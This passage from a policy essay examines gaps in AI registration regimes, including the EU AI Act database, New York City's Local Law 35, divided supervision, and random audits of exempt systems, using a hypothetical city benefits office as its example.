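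The register has nothing for January because the exemption has a gap. If a vendor sold software specifically for sorting benefit claims into folders and judged it not high-risk, the vendor would have to register it. But the city is using a general product, and it appears to become a provider only when its use becomes high-risk, so nobody would have to record the January use. When the manager changed the instruction in March, the register would have no earlier entry to update, and no outsider would know that the office used an assistant.

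In New York City, Local Law 35 would probably require an entry in March if the benefits agency agreed that the tool materially affected the public. The entry would describe the use and name the vendor. The state's list of frontier developers might include the model's developer, but the two lists have no common reference number.

The EU database only partly links uses of AI to the models behind them. A public deployer must give the web address of the provider's entry, which connects the use to the product, but the provider's form has no field for the general model inside the product. Suppose engineers discovered that a popular model often misread handwritten dates. Officials trying to find every benefits office that relied on it would have to ask each provider which model it used. One extra field for the model's name and version would let them search the database instead. Providers would have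 to update the field whenever they switched models, which they may do several times a year.

Supervision is also divided. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, under the Omnibus, most systems that a model's developer builds on its own model. The city and the model's developer are separate organizations, so a national authority would probably supervise the city's system. That authority would have to learn of the misread dates from the AI Office, and the two would be looking at different filings.

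### Why city registers' failures are likely to recur

Of the registers governments now plan, the EU database is the most likely to repeat the cities' problems, partly because so many organizations must file. Every company that sells a system in a listed area must do so, as must every public body that uses one, whereas a frontier registry needs filings from only a handful of well-known companies. New York City names the agencies that reported nothing, but the EU can't do the same because nobody has a list of the organizations that must file.

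The categories are also much more open to interpretation than a compute threshold. Nobody can measure "narrow", "preparatory" or "significant", and even guidelines with hundreds of examples will leave many tools hard to classify.

The organization that interprets these words would also have to do the extra work, which may help explain why Dutch agencies rated so few of their systems high-risk and California's agencies reported none. Penalties may not change this incentive much for public bodies, because each EU country decides whether and how much to fine its own authorities.

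The EU has an advantage over the cities because it has a list of exempt systems. An authority could draw 100 of them at random, request their assessments and test the systems. If it found that 12 were high-risk, it could estimate that between about 6 and 18 percent of all exempt systems were in the wrong category. Publishing the result would show legislators whether self-classification was working and show providers that they had a real chance of being checked. An authority could not have done this if the Commission had succeeded in ending registration for exempt systems.

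The sample would miss providers that never registered and the benefits office that changed one instruction in March. To find them, authorities would have to search public contracts and software licenses, and ask offices with general assistants what staff use them for.
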